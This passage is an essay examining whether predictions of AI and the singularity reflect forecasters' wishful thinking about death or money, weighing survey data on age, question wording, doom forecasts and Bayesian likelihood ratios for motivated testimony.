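In the second group, everyone under 60 expects to see AI, although none of them has considered his own death. The sixty-year-olds appear to fit the law perfectly. If most of Maes's forecasters in 1993 were in their late forties and expected uploading in 20 to 25 years, those forecasters would have named dates close to their seventieth birthdays. A researcher needs forecasters of very different ages to tell the two habits apart. In Sotala's data, younger people are more likely to predict AI within their lifetimes, as we would expect if age had no influence on the wait they predict.

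A predicted date within the forecaster's lifetime is weak evidence of wishful thinking. Suppose 90 percent of wishful forecasters would give such a date, and so would 70 percent of people who simply expect fast progress. Such a date then raises the odds that the forecaster is wishful by a factor of only 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3.

Public forecasters are also unrepresentative, because someone who expects AI in 300 years has little reason to write a book about it. AI Impacts compared voluntary public statements with surveys of similar people and found that the surveys tended to give dates about a decade later. This self-selection can make public forecasts skew early even if every forecaster is honest.

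### Age in large surveys of researchers

Surveys reduce this problem by asking people who haven't volunteered an opinion. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, questioned 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Their combined forecast was a 50 percent chance that within 45 years machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

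They also tested whether seniority, measured in years since the start of a doctorate, predicted the answer. If researchers were trying to fit AI's arrival into their own lives, the more senior ones, who are usually older, should expect it sooner. They expected it slightly later, with the expected wait rising by about 10 percent for each standard step up in seniority. The margin of error ran from 15 percent shorter to 42 percent longer, and the p-value was 0.47, so the result is compatible with no effect. The test was not powerful, because half of the respondents had careers of six years or less and the sample probably included few people close to the end of their lives.

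Other influences were much stronger. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected these machines in 30 years, while those from North America expected them in 74. Life expectancy can't explain that gap. A separate group answered a similar question about when machines could do every *occupation*, and gave 122 years instead of 45. A thirty-year-old would be 75 in 45 years and 152 in 122, so the wording of a question can move the event from within a person's lifetime to long after it.

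Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, found the same sensitivity in a survey they began in 2019. Some researchers named the year by which AI would have a given probability of arriving, while others gave the probability for a given year. The first group's expected waits were 57 percent shorter. In a model that included both personal characteristics and features of the survey, only this difference in wording clearly predicted the forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, also warns about wording and adds that surveys may attract too many researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential.

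Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed 49 people from the earlier survey. In a little over three years, the group's even-odds date moved from 2062 to 2076. Someone who was 40 at the time of the first survey would be 86 in 2062 and 100 in 2076. The group was so small that the shift could be due to chance, but wishful thinking would have moved the date earlier.

Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved the other way, and much further. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, in 2018 he gave a 30 percent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040, which perhaps implied an even chance by about 2070. By November 2025 he expected AGI around 2030. His life expectancy can hardly have changed by 40 years in that time, so it can't explain the change in his forecast.

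### Forecasts of doom

Many of the people who expect superintelligence soon think it could kill them, which counts against the idea that a wish to avoid death motivates their forecasts. In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, machines wipe out humanity. Yudkowsky expects everyone to die if anyone builds a superintelligence with present methods. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), 20 of the 25 researchers interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

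Good became less hopeful over time. In 1965 he wrote that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In an autobiographical note from 1998, when he was about 81, he suspected that "extinction" should replace "survival". If a fear of death had been shaping his views, it should have made him more hopeful as he got older.

Only a minority of AI researchers expect AI to end in catastrophe. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. Half gave 5 percent or less, and the average was 16.2 percent. The paper's own respondents, who had chosen to attend a Harvard event about this risk, gave an average of 50.5 percent before it began. Most researchers could therefore hope to benefit from an early singularity,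 but the charge of wishful thinking doesn't fit people like those in the Harvard audience.

A critic could argue that pessimists have a different motive, such as wanting to live at the most important moment in history, which either paradise or extinction would satisfy. This may be true of some people, but it is a new claim and needs its own evidence, because a critic who changes the motive to suit each forecast can explain any forecast.

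AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* suggests that the law might hold for uploading, which could directly save a person from death, even though it seems to fail for human-level AI, which might not. This would reconcile Maes's result with the later ones. The page also proposes a better test of wishful thinking, checking whether people who expect AI to be good for humanity also expect it sooner. Respondents to both large surveys answered questions about timing and consequences, so researchers could run this test on existing answers. A link wouldn't prove wishful thinking, because people who work on AI may both know more about its progress and like it more.

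### Experiments on reminders of death

Psychologists have tried to test directly whether thinking about death changes people's beliefs. In a typical experiment, half the participants write about their own death and the other half write about something unpleasant but harmless, such as toothache, and the psychologists then compare the two groups' opinions. In 2018 Uri Lifshin and colleagues reported that reminders of death made less religious people more supportive of extending life indefinitely.

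However, the method is in doubt. Many Labs 4, a replication project published in 2022, repeated a well-known early experiment in which reminders of death had made Americans more defensive about their country. It tested about 2,200 people at 21 laboratories and found little or no effect overall. Some supporters of the theory dispute how the project analysed its data, but a result that depends on such choices is weak evidence for a claim about forecasters.

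Supporting life extension is different from expecting it soon. To test whether thoughts of death affect forecasts, researchers could remind half of a group of forecasters about death and then ask all of them when they expect the singularity.

### The genetic fallacy and the stopped clock

Even if a forecaster expects the singularity because he is afraid of dying, and the evidence for this is weak, it doesn't follow that the singularity won't happen. Judging a claim false because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure while dreaming about a snake biting its own tail. Dreams are a poor source of chemistry, but chemists tested the idea and found that benzene molecules are rings.

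There is also a legitimate way to argue from the origin of a belief. If you read three o'clock from a clock on the wall and then learn that it stopped last week, you lose your reason for thinking it is three o'clock, because the clock would have shown three whatever the time was. It could still be three o'clock. A debunking argument likewise shows that a belief is unjustified, but not that it is false, by showing that the believer would have held it whether or not it was true.

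A debunking argument fails if the believer has another good reason for the belief. A critic of the singularity would have to show that the wish to live forever produced the belief and that nothing else supports it. The argument may work against someone who has never looked at any evidence and believes in the singularity because it is comforting, but it doesn't work against someone who has read METR's measurements and drawn a conclusion from them, even if they also want to live forever.

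Kurzweil presumably both wishes for the singularity and has evidence for it, and his age can't show which of these his forecast depends on. A better question is whether his forecast responds to events. Here the critics have some evidence, because Kurzweil has kept the dates of 2029 and 2045 for about two decades, although the price of computing fell much more slowly than his formula implied. Kokotajlo has moved his dates both earlier and later. His forecasts may still be wrong, but they seem to respond to events.

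### How much a motivated forecast is worth

Many people have neither the time nor the training to study the evidence, so they ask whom to trust. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, Bill Gates once said that nobody was better than Kurzweil at predicting the future of AI. Kurzweil's motives matter to someone who relies on a recommendation like that.

Listeners can weigh one person's prediction by the same ratio as the agreement of many believers. Suppose a disinterested expert would predict the singularity with a probability of 0.75 if it is coming and 0.25 if it isn't. Her prediction is then worth 3 to 1. A forecaster who longs for it might predict it with a probability of 0.9 if it is coming and 0.8 if it isn't, so his prediction is worth only about 1.1 to 1. For a listener who began by giving the singularity a 20 percent chance, the results are:

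| What the listener hears | Strength of the evidence | Listener's new estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The disinterested expert predicts it | 3 to 1 in favour | 43% |
| The motivated forecaster predicts it | 1.1 to 1 in favour | 22% |
| The motivated forecaster says it isn't coming | 2 to 1 against | 11% |

If a forecaster wants the singularity to happen, his prediction that it will is very weak evidence for it, but it doesn't count against it. It would count against the singularity only if he were more likely to predict it when it wasn't coming than when it was. His denial would be much stronger evidence than his prediction, because it would go against what he wants.

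Agreement among many forecasters adds little evidence if they aren't independent. Ten motivated forecasters who had reached their views separately would together provide evidence of about 3.2 to 1, slightly stronger than that from the one disinterested expert. If nine of them got the idea from Kurzweil's books, their agreement is little more evidence than Kurzweil's forecast alone.

The figures of 0.9 and 0.8 are only an example, and a critic who uses such figures has to defend them. The studies of age and lifespan tested for this bias and found little sign of it.

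None of this affects published data, as long as others can check them. The Singularity Institute, for example, had an obvious interest in AI predictions when it paid for the dataset of them. Armstrong and Sotala made the data public, so Grace could find their mistake without considering anyone's motives.

### Commercial interest

Money is a more obvious motive than immortality for many of today's forecasters. Seyringer (2014), in *Post-zerebrale Utopien*, quotes the philosopher Colin McGinn's *New York Times* review of books by Kurzweil, Moravec and the physicist Neil Gershenfeld. McGinn wondered whether the whole idea was "just a clever marketing ploy for the investment-hungry artificial intelligence industry".

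A writer in *The case for AGI by 2030*, a forum discussion, distrusts the dates that technology executives give. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had said that something much like AGI was two to three years away, and about 20 months later he still seemed to be giving the same estimate. Elon Musk had predicted almost every year from 2015 to 2025 that fully self-driving cars were about a year away. A forecaster may move a date back once because they think the chance of success is the same each year. But being wrong ten times in a row should make the forecaster less confident, and if it doesn't, listeners have good reason to ignore the next forecast.

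The arithmetic for financial motives is the same as for immortality. A chief executive who needs investors will probably say that AGI is near whether or not it is, so the statement alone is weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio little above 1 to 1. But executives also see unreleased models and internal results, so they may know more than anyone outside the company. They can share that knowledge by publishing something that others can test. A company's own measurements are stronger evidence than testimony but weaker than public data, and they become more convincing when outsiders can repeat them.

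It is hard to separate commercial interest from honest belief. In the cleaned dataset, the typical AGI researcher since 2000 predicted human-level AI by 2033, while the typical researcher in other areas of AI predicted it by 2051. AGI researchers might be too optimistic because their funding and reputation depend on the subject, but they may also know more about it. Or perhaps they chose the field because they already thought success was near, in which case their belief led to their commercial interest.

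### The sceptics' motives

Sceptics have motives too. Turing described one in 1950 as the "Heads in the Sand" objection, which holds that thinking machines would be so dreadful that we had better hope and believe they are impossible. He suspected it was strongest among intellectual people, because they value the power of thinking more than others do and tend to base their belief in human superiority on it. He did not think the objection needed refuting and suggested consolation instead.

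A sceptic may also have a motive, such as a career built on a rival approach to AI or readers who expect scornful columns. Anyone who thinks superintelligence would be deadly has a reason to hope that it is far away. If someone with such a motive has a 0.9 probability of denying that the singularity is coming when it isn't, and a 0.8 probability when it is, the denial is evidence of only about 1.1 to 1 against the singularity. The motivated forecaster's prediction is equally weak evidence in favour. These motives don't affect the evidence that research on computer chips has become less productive, since anyone can examine the figures.

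Brooks will be 95 in 2050, the year he treats as the end of his lifetime, and he predicts that several technologies will arrive after that. Readers can judge these predictions by the state of robotics without knowing when he was born, so his lifetime matters little to the assessment.
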